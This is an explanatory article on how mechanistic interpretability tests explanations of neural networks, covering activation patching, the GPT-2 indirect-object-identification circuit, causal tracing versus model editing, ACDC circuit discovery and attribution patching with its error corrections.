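# Activation patching, causal scrubbing and causal abstraction: how explanations of neural networks are tested, and what the tests miss

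## What is tested: networks, interventions and kinds of claim

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers that govern those steps, so nobody can look up how a finished network performs a particular task. Researchers propose explanations and test them by changing the numbers the network computes partway through a run, then measuring how the output changes. The three main families of tests are activation patching, causal scrubbing and causal abstraction, and they support conclusions of very different strength.

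### Transformers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers updates these vectors. Each layer usually has a set of attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's prediction for the next token.

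Activations are the numbers that a part of the network produces while the network processes one input. A component is a part that researchers can intervene on, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a learned feature (a direction in activation space found by a separate training procedure).

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how these components fit together. Each token position has a residual stream, a running sum of vectors. A component reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. At the end of the last layer, the stream at a given position is therefore a plain sum:

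final stream = initial token vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

The stream itself does no processing. An attention head does two separable jobs on it. The head compares a "query" vector at the current position with "key" vectors at earlier positions to determine which of them to read from, and it uses a "value" vector to determine what to carry over. Researchers say a head "attends to" the positions it reads from most.

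What a component writes stays in the stream until a later component cancels it, so two components many layers apart can work together. *Talking Heads*, a later study of two language models, found that early layers write features into small subspaces of the stream, a few directions out of hundreds, and later layers read them from there. Information can also bypass a component by staying in the stream or by passing through another head in the same layer. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the architecture guarantees such a bypass for every component.

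If a researcher overwrites the output of one attention head and the model's answer barely changes, the head may do nothing for the task, or later components may have read the same information from elsewhere in the residual stream. Overwriting that one head cannot show which explanation is right.

### Why researchers intervene

Before interventions became common, researchers mostly studied activations with probing classifiers, which are small models trained to predict a property of the text, such as a word's grammatical role, from the activations of one layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the heyday of this work to 2016–2019 and credits it with a rich catalogue of the information present in activations.

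Finding information in a model's activations is only weak evidence that the model uses it, though. The number of letters in a name is probably recoverable just because each name has its own vector, and a model doesn't need the letter count to fill in a missing name. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out that such information may be present by coincidence, and that it is hard to separate what the network has learned from what the probe has learned during its own training.

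An intervention asks a different question. The researcher sets an activation to some other value, leaves the input and the rest of the machinery alone, lets the model finish its run, and compares outputs. If the output changes, something downstream depends on that activation. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the measured quantity, the indirect effect, as

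IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where x is the input, m is the output measure, z₁ is the value that the component z takes in a normal run, and z₂ is the substitute that the researcher imposes. The substitute may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's value on another input.

Vig and colleagues gave a language model the prompt "The nurse said that". It assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. To measure how much of this shift passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes for "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

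Networks are unusually good subjects for this kind of experiment because a researcher can run the same sentence through the same network as often as needed, under any intervention. Drug trials have to compare groups of patients, since a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. But the effect measured in a network depends on the inputs, the substitute value and the output measure that the researcher chose, so it may not generalize to other choices.

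### The standard test case: indirect object identification

Researchers have tried most of these tests on the explanation in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a paper written mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It explains how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers), performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

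The main measure is the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, it averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups, carries out this procedure. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour.

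| Group | Heads | Position where it acts | Role according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | The token after the first "John" | Records there that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals that the name has occurred already, and where |
| Induction | 4 | The second "John" | Produces the same signal by another route, using the record left by the previous token heads |
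| S-inhibition | 4 | The last token | Picks up the signal and turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | The last token | Attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | The last token | Writes against the name it attends to, which lowers the score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | The last token | Copies names to the output mainly when the name movers are missing |

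A well-aimed intervention can reveal what information the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. It might be the identity of the repeated name or the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four heads with their outputs on altered sentences, in which the identity, the position or both pointed to the wrong name. Misleading identity information cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Misleading position information cut it to −0.99, so the model preferred "John", and the two together cut it to −3.16. The heads therefore transmit both kinds of information, and position has the larger effect.

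Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers through a different kind of experiment. Several groups contained heads with nearly identical functions, which suggested redundancy, so they knocked out all three name movers at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. No name repeats in those sentences, so the average keeps the grammatical information but removes the clue to the answer. They expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

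When Wang and colleagues repeated their search in the damaged model, other heads were doing the copying, and one of the negative name movers had begun to contribute. They kept the eight strongest heads that belonged to no other group. Four of these behave much like name movers. The other four vary, and one of them favours the first "John". Wang and colleagues suspected that these backups resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random, but they left the cause open. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that searches over combinations of heads, which revealed the backups, do not scale and are no longer standard practice.

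The circuit also covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout. In early checks, they found that the model could do without any one MLP after the first layer but failed when they removed all of those later MLPs together. The reported number of heads also varies, and the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28.

This is now a historical result about a very small model, but researchers still return to it because few explanations of real language models are as detailed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider it the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model, and they report that methods for locating behaviour are tested against it most often. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier findings are available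 for comparison. That study reports 79.7% accuracy, well below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues report, probably because the two figures measure different things. It is easier for the right name to outscore one rival name than to outscore every other token.

Because this circuit is well known, an automated research agent that reports finding it may also just be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main head groups but credits the work to Anthropic.

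### Four kinds of claim

Someone who has studied the IOI circuit might make any of four claims about it, and can easily shift from one to another without noticing.

The most modest claim is that a component matters. For example, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), one of the name movers, matters to the task if changing its output changes the answer on the chosen inputs. Activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another, tests this claim directly. A clear effect is good evidence that the component matters, but a null result is much weaker evidence that it is idle, as the backup heads show.

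Claiming that a circuit produces the behaviour requires more evidence. To test this claim, the researcher knocks out everything outside the 26 heads except the parts the analysis leaves untouched (here, the MLPs), and checks whether the model still picks the right name. If it does, the remaining parts are enough to produce the behaviour under the conditions of the test. The test doesn't show how they produce it, or whether the intact model also relies on other parts.

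A claim that the network carries out a particular algorithm includes a claim about what its parts represent. If the network finds the repeated name and discards it, some activations must represent which name is repeated, and altering them must change the answer as the algorithm predicts. The experiment on the S-inhibition heads provides some evidence of this kind. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction extend this approach to whole hypotheses. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with others that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable and checks that the network's behaviour stays the same. Causal abstraction checks that the algorithm and the network respond alike to matching interventions.

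The last kind of claim is that nothing else contributes. It covers every other component, including those that act only when others fail. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone have more than 10⁴³ subsets, and MLPs, token positions and different inputs add further combinations. No test in the three families examines more than a tiny fraction of these. Knocking out chosen groups of components can refute the claim, and many failed attempts to refute it lend it some support.

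The order reflects how much evidence each claim needs, not a strict logical sequence. A researcher could in principle have a full list of the parts and still not know the algorithm. Researchers also disagree about what "algorithm" implies. Mueller and colleagues treat it as essentially a complete causal graph that explains how the model will generalise, so for them a claim about the algorithm includes the claim that nothing else contributes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, look for algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of the network, which may leave things out. The same experimental result can therefore count as success under the second definition and as unfinished work under the first.

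### Where the tests come from

The statistical ideas are older than the language models. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, considered a drug that causes headaches, so that patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. He defined the natural indirect effect by imagining that the drug is withheld but each patient is given the aspirin they would have taken under treatment. Vig and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2020, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger and colleagues wrote down a hypothesis as a causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each. They then used interchange interventions, which swap in activations from a second input, to check whether the network behaved as the model predicted. Kevin Meng and colleagues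 introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) and used it to trace the recall of facts to MLP layers. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the procedure as three runs: a normal one, one with noise added to the words that name the subject, and a noisy one in which the researcher restores a single activation from the normal run. Also in 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* turned the swapping of activations into a test of complete hypotheses, by resampling activations that a hypothesis implies can be changed without harming the behaviour. Interchange intervention, causal tracing and activation patching are largely different names for one operation. The three families of method, activation patching, causal scrubbing and causal abstraction, differ in how much the researcher has to predict before carrying it out.

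## Running an activation patching experiment

With activation patching, a researcher has to predict less than with causal scrubbing or causal abstraction. The researcher needs only two inputs on which the network behaves differently, and the experiment measures how much of that difference passes through a chosen component. The procedure is short, but it involves several choices that can change which components appear to matter.

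### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know which attention heads GPT-2 small uses for the IOI task. They first define the behaviour and choose a metric for it, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". They then build pairs of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt is similar but removes or reverses the behaviour. For example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Both prompts need the same number of tokens because the researcher copies activations from one run into the same token positions in the other.

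The researcher runs the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and stores the activations. They then run it on the corrupted prompt again, replacing one head's output with its stored value from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream, and the researcher records the metric. They repeat this for each head separately, so 144 heads require 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts.

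Raw scores are hard to compare across prompts and models, so researchers usually normalise them:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has closed half the gap. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean score. The effect is negative if the patch pushes the score below the corrupted run's, and greater than 1 if it pushes the score above the clean run's. The effect also depends on the state of the other components, so a value of 0.5 doesn't mean that the head performs half of the computation.

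Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compute this ratio for each fact they test and average the ratios. If a pair's clean and corrupted scores barely differ, its ratio has a tiny denominator and can distort the average, so it is worth checking first that the corruption changes the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with large targets, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to single heads, MLPs or neurons, and finally to path patching, which limits a patch to the connection between two components. They also distinguish exploratory experiments, which patch components one at a time to form a hypothesis, from confirmatory ones, which patch many components at once to check a proposed circuit.

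### Noising and denoising

The experiment above put clean activations into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. In noising, the researcher puts corrupted activations into a clean run and looks for patches that break the behaviour. To express the damage on the same scale, the researcher can compute (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted), the drop caused by the patch as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

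Noising and denoising can give opposite results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed an output. Both are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. In an AND circuit the output is on only if both components are on, while in an OR circuit it is on if at least one is.

| Circuit and experiment | Output before patching | Output after patching A | Output after patching B | Components found |
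|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, noising | 1 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| AND, denoising | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| OR, noising | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| OR, denoising | 0 | 1 | 1 | Both |

Denoising A doesn't change the AND circuit's output because B is still off, and noising A doesn't change the OR circuit's output because B is still on. Transformers contain both kinds of structure. A head that needs the output of an earlier head behaves like part of an AND circuit, while redundant heads, such as the name movers and their backups in the IOI circuit, behave more like an OR circuit.

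The match with real networks is only approximate, because backups often make up for just part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups replaced about 70% of a missing component's contribution. The remaining 30% is usually still visible in a noising experiment. But the backups in the IOI circuit hid almost the whole loss, so researchers can't count on seeing part of it.

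Researchers often call a component "necessary" if noising it breaks the behaviour, and "sufficient" if denoising it restores the behaviour. These labels hold only under the conditions of the experiment. In the OR circuit, neither A nor B is necessary while the other is on, yet the output needs at least one of them. A network can therefore compute a behaviour for which no component is individually necessary. In the AND circuit, neither component is sufficient while the other is off, although the output needs both.

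Calling a component "sufficient" can also overstate what it does. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already includes the effect of everything upstream. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because the neuron still receives a random word in place of "Peace". Noising reveals the head, the neuron and both words.

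If a researcher copied the entire residual stream at the last position after the last layer, the effect would be 1 for any task, because the model computes its final scores only from that vector. Successful denoising thus identifies a place that the relevant information passes through, but not the whole route. A researcher who wants to find the route should patch in both directions.

### What to change in the prompt

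Patching can reveal only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. If one prompt begins "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and the other "Joe Biden is the leader of", the experiment can find components that process the person's identity. It will miss any that encode that the answer should be a country, because their activations are the same in both runs.

This also makes patching more selective than replacing activations with zeros, which removes everything they contain. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", a researcher can patch from "The Louvre is in" to find where the model processes the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would show where the model represents the language.

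Different small changes to the IOI prompt likewise let the experimenter trace different information. The table adapts a list by Heimersheim and Nanda to the clean prompt "Mary and John … John", whose right answer is "Mary".

| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary and John … Mary" | The right name is now "John", the second name in the sentence | The identity and position of the right name |
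| "John and Mary … Mary" | The right name is now "John", but it still comes first | The identity of the right name, not its position |
| "Mary and John … Alice" | No name occurs twice | The detection of a repeated name |
| "Alice and Bob … Carol" | All three names change and none repeats | All parts of the process that depend on the names |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploration, since these help show what each component tracks. For confirmation, they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle.

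Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measured how much such choices matter by repeating several published experiments with different corruptions and metrics, using denoising throughout. For the IOI task, they averaged over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads.

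Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" and measuring the logit difference revealed seven heads: one of the three name movers, both negative name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and one induction head. Leaving the second "John" alone and replacing the first two names with random ones revealed all three name movers and both negative name movers but no other heads, so a researcher who ran only this experiment would have missed the S-inhibition heads. Together, the two experiments found nine of the 26 heads in the circuit.

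### How to corrupt it

Researchers commonly corrupt a prompt by either swapping tokens or adding Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution) to the initial vectors of the important tokens. Meng and colleagues used noise for causal tracing. Noise is convenient because the researcher doesn't have to find a second prompt of matching length and structure. Swapping tokens takes more work, but it produces an ordinary sentence with a definite wrong answer, which the logit difference requires.

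To compare the two methods on factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They ran the prompts through GPT-2 XL and restored MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, five adjacent layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak almost disappeared when they swapped tokens instead. Across different numbers of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped tokens. The difference matters because Meng and colleagues had used such a peak as evidence that MLPs in this part of the network recall facts.

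Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, however. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swapping numbers gave a sharper peak than noise for addition and subtraction, by a factor of up to four, and the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism being studied, because it produces vectors that never occurred in training. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers direct 58% of their attention to the right name. Swapping the tokens keeps this pattern but reverses the names. With noise, the heads direct 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04 after a token swap but only to 0.49 after noise. Noise also made one of the duplicate token heads look harmful, although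 Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it favours swapping tokens wherever suitable pairs exist.

The strength of the noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still answer correctly, which leaves nothing for a patch to restore.

Replacing all the names with unrelated ones avoids noise and still removes all the information needed to solve the original problem. This suits a broad search for components, but it reduces the probability of the original answer almost to zero, which rules out some metrics.

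### Which metric to use

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda. It cancels out irrelevant effects. For example, a head that raises the logits of all names equally leaves the difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. The logit difference also suits transformers because their components add vectors to the residual stream, so each adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. The effect on probability is less consistent, since adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

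In denoising experiments, probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because it cannot fall below zero. After the token swap in the IOI task, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so patching in a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027. Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, lowered the probability by 0.022, which was too small to detect, but the logit difference revealed it. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names instead, the starting probability was 0.0005, and Zhang and Nanda could detect neither negative name mover by probability.

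The choice of metric can also change where an effect appears to be. In the factual recall experiment with swapped tokens, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers, then divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability but 1.22 when they measured the logit difference, so processing seems concentrated at the last token under the first metric and spread almost evenly under the second.

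Accuracy is easy to understand, but it changes only when the model's top answer changes. If several components each contribute to an answer but none can change it alone, accuracy gives them all a score of zero. Accuracy works better for confirming a circuit, where the question is whether the model still gets the right answer.

The logit difference can also mislead. In the earlier example, it was 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If a patch damages the model so that it gives both names the same score, the difference becomes 0. The normalised effect is then (0 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.33, which looks like a one-third recovery even though the patch restored no information about the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the scores of the two answers separately. They also suggest recording several metrics and investigating any disagreement between them, since computing a metric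 takes very little compute compared with running the model.

### One layer or several

Restoring a single MLP layer often has little effect, so Meng and colleagues restored a window of several adjacent layers at once and moved it through the network. This can reveal a contribution too weak to see in any one layer. However, the result applies to the whole window, even though researchers usually plot it at the middle layer.

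Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching a window of layers together with the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. In GPT-2 XL, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the highest joint effect was 1.40 times the highest sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Single layers showed only a weak peak. The layers in a window may do something together that none can do alone. Restoring them together may also stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

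### Two experiments from 2026

Researchers now use patching to study tasks very different from completing short sentences. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) studied what language models do when a comment or function name contradicts the code. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs. In the first program in each set, the words and the code agree. They changed the words in the second, for instance from "even" to "odd", and the code in the third. They made sure the changes took up the same number of tokens in all four models they tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

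The models often followed the misleading words. To find out where this happened, Abdelsalam and colleagues patched the residual stream at every layer and token, in both directions, while the models predicted a program's output. In early layers, the prediction shifted when they patched the changed words or code. In middle layers, it shifted when they patched a few tokens between the change and the end of the prompt, and in late layers, when they patched the end of the prompt. The results show the route the conflicting information takes, but not how the models weigh words against code.

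Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied patching to two models that control robots, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. These models output movements, so researchers have no correct token whose score they could measure. Wulff and Cangelosi instead used the training loss, which measures how far the predicted movement is from a recorded demonstration. A lower loss is better, but the normalisation formula would still work because its numerator and denominator both change sign.

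Wulff and Cangelosi corrupted the instructions given to two models in five ways: they used synonyms, used more general words, reversed directions, named objects absent from the scene, or deleted the text. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, and much less to general wording or absent objects. With only one kind of corruption, they could have concluded that the models rely heavily on language or that they almost ignore it, depending on which kind they chose. They note that their results show whether and where an instruction influences the movement, but not whether the model interprets it correctly.

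### Why a location is not a place to edit

A successful patch shows that an activation carries information that matters to the difference between two prompts, but not that the nearby weights store this information or that changing them is the best way to change the behaviour. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to apply ROME, their method for rewriting a fact by changing one weight matrix in an MLP layer. ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm the location that causal tracing had identified.

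Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and measured the tracing effect at different layers, using noise and windows of five layers. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest possible increase. If tracing identifies the best place to edit, edits should succeed most at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

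Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain within most layers and could hide a real connection. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The match did not improve when they edited the same five layers that tracing had restored.

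Hase and colleagues think causal tracing answers a different question from the one model editing raises, not that it is wrong. Tracing shows where a running model carries a piece of information, while someone editing the model needs to know where a change will override that information. All the layers write to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override what others have contributed. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for a claimed location, since edits elsewhere may work just as well.

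Later results suggest that tracing is more useful for finding a general region than for choosing a layer for a particular fact. Park and Jo traced facts in ordinary language models and in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens step by step instead of writing from left to right. In both kinds of model, tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and edits also worked best in roughly that region. The best layers for editing didn't exactly match the tracing results, so Park and Jo chose them by testing edits directly.

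The wording of the prompt can change the layer to which an individual fact is traced. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing and editing facts, traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of". Two other phrasings gave layers 12 and 20. For the Space Needle and Seattle, rewording the prompt changed the layer from 18 to 14. These are single examples, but a method that edits one layer would have to choose which of these layers to edit.

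Other researchers have tried to locate facts differently. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the MLP layers that look up a fact from the components that later extract it for the answer. Causal tracing selects components by their effect on the output, so an edit based on it might fail when someone extracts the fact in another way. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead of whole layers. It reports more successful edits than methods based on causal tracing, with less damage to similar but unrelated facts. Finer localisation may therefore help with editing even when layer-level tracing does not.

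Successful edits still don't establish which method found the true location, and neither does comparing two localisation methods, since they may agree and both be wrong. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from language models, specifies which parameters will store the information before the model is trained on it. Researchers can then compare the location a method identifies with the one they chose.

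## Finding and scoring a circuit

Activation patching gives researchers a list of components that matter to a behaviour. The list doesn't show how information passes between them, or whether they can produce the behaviour without the rest of the network. To turn the list into a circuit, researchers test the connections between components, drop those that make no difference, and check how well the remaining parts work on their own.

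*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine that many earlier studies had followed. After setting up a patching experiment, the researcher patches repeatedly to remove as many parts of the network as possible. The researcher usually starts at the output and finds the components that affect it directly, then the components that affect those, and so on back to the input.

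### Path patching

In ordinary patching, every later component can read the altered output from the residual stream. Path patching changes only what one component sends to another. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an S-inhibition head acts directly on head 9.9, a name mover in the IOI circuit. The name mover's input is a sum that includes the S-inhibition head's output, so the researcher can replace that one term:

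patched input = clean input − S-inhibition head's clean output + S-inhibition head's corrupted output

The name mover computes its output from the patched input, while every other component that reads from the S-inhibition head still receives the clean value. If the logit difference falls, the direct connection carries information that contributes to it. The researcher can narrow the test by patching only the name mover's query, which helps determine where the head attends, and leaving its keys and values clean.

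A connection between two components is an edge, and a path is a chain of edges. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the IOI circuit, but they chose by hand which paths to test. Testing every complete path from input to output is often infeasible because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Testing single edges is more manageable, since GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of them by Conmy and colleagues' count.

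### ACDC: pruning one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole network and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it tries removing the incoming edges one by one. To remove an edge, it replaces the clean value on that edge with the value from the corrupted prompt.

After each removal, ACDC compares the pruned network's predictions with the full model's. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. It leaves the edge out for good if

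divergence without the edge − divergence with the edge < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Otherwise it puts the edge back. Suppose the divergence is 0.050 with an edge and 0.052 without it. A threshold of 0.01 removes the edge, while a threshold of 0.001 keeps it, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. Five hundred removals that each add 0.002 would raise the divergence by 1, so the researcher still has to test the finished circuit.

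Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on a task that other researchers had already analysed by hand, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. The earlier analysis had found all 68, and they included all five types of component in the known circuit.

The algorithm was less reliable elsewhere. Its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts. On the IOI task, it did worse with the logit difference than with the KL divergence. In one case, the order in which it tested edges also changed the result. This can happen when two edges carry the same information, because ACDC can drop whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other.

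### Attribution patching

ACDC and exact patching both need a separate run of the model for every edge. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that exact patching of edges took too long on their larger models. Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by estimating every edge's effect at once.

Let M(a) be the metric as a function of one component's activation a, with the rest of the computation as usual. Patching changes the activation by δ, so the exact effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). For a small change, the first-order Taylor approximation gives

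M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ

and therefore

effect ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in the activation. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust a network's weights, gives the gradients for all activations at once. For each pair of prompts, the researcher needs two forward passes to find δ and one backward pass, whether scoring 144 heads or 32,000 edges. Patching each edge exactly would take about 32,000 forward passes. The version for edges, called edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

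The estimate can fail badly when an effect levels off. Suppose the metric equals the activation a when a is between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for any larger a. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Exact noising lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the component accounts for the whole result. But the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so the estimate is 0 × (−3) = 0. Denoising starts from a = 0, where the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 1 × 3 = 3, three times the true effect.

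Attention can level off in this way when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, because a slightly stronger match between query and key then hardly changes the head's output. A researcher who discards every component with a low estimate may therefore discard some that are working at full strength.

### Improving the estimate

Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations. In the example above, five evenly spaced points fall at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, and only the first lies on the slope. The average gradient is 0.2, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives an estimated effect of 0.6. Ten points give 0.9, close to the true value of 1.

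EAP-IG applies this idea to edges, and researchers use two versions of it. One moves the input vectors gradually from one prompt to the other, and all the activations change with them. The other moves the activations themselves, layer by layer. The number of passes grows with the number of steps in the input version, and with the number of steps times the number of layers in the activation version. With the five steps Mueller and colleagues used, the input version needs roughly 5 passes on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and the activation version needs roughly 60.

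Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add the next term of the Taylor series:

effect ≈ ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The method doesn't need to build this large matrix, because a second backward pass computes Hδ directly. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the later part of the network responds to a patch. The curvature of the patched component was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that caused the error, which explains why earlier corrections based on the component alone were inadequate.

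For large patches, δ is divided into several smaller steps, and each step is corrected. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads or neurons with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
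| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

The correction works very well for some tasks and barely helps with others. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, the error is still about half the range of the true effects. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and doubles the error. A one-step correction would also fail in the flat example above, because the second derivative is also zero at a = 3.

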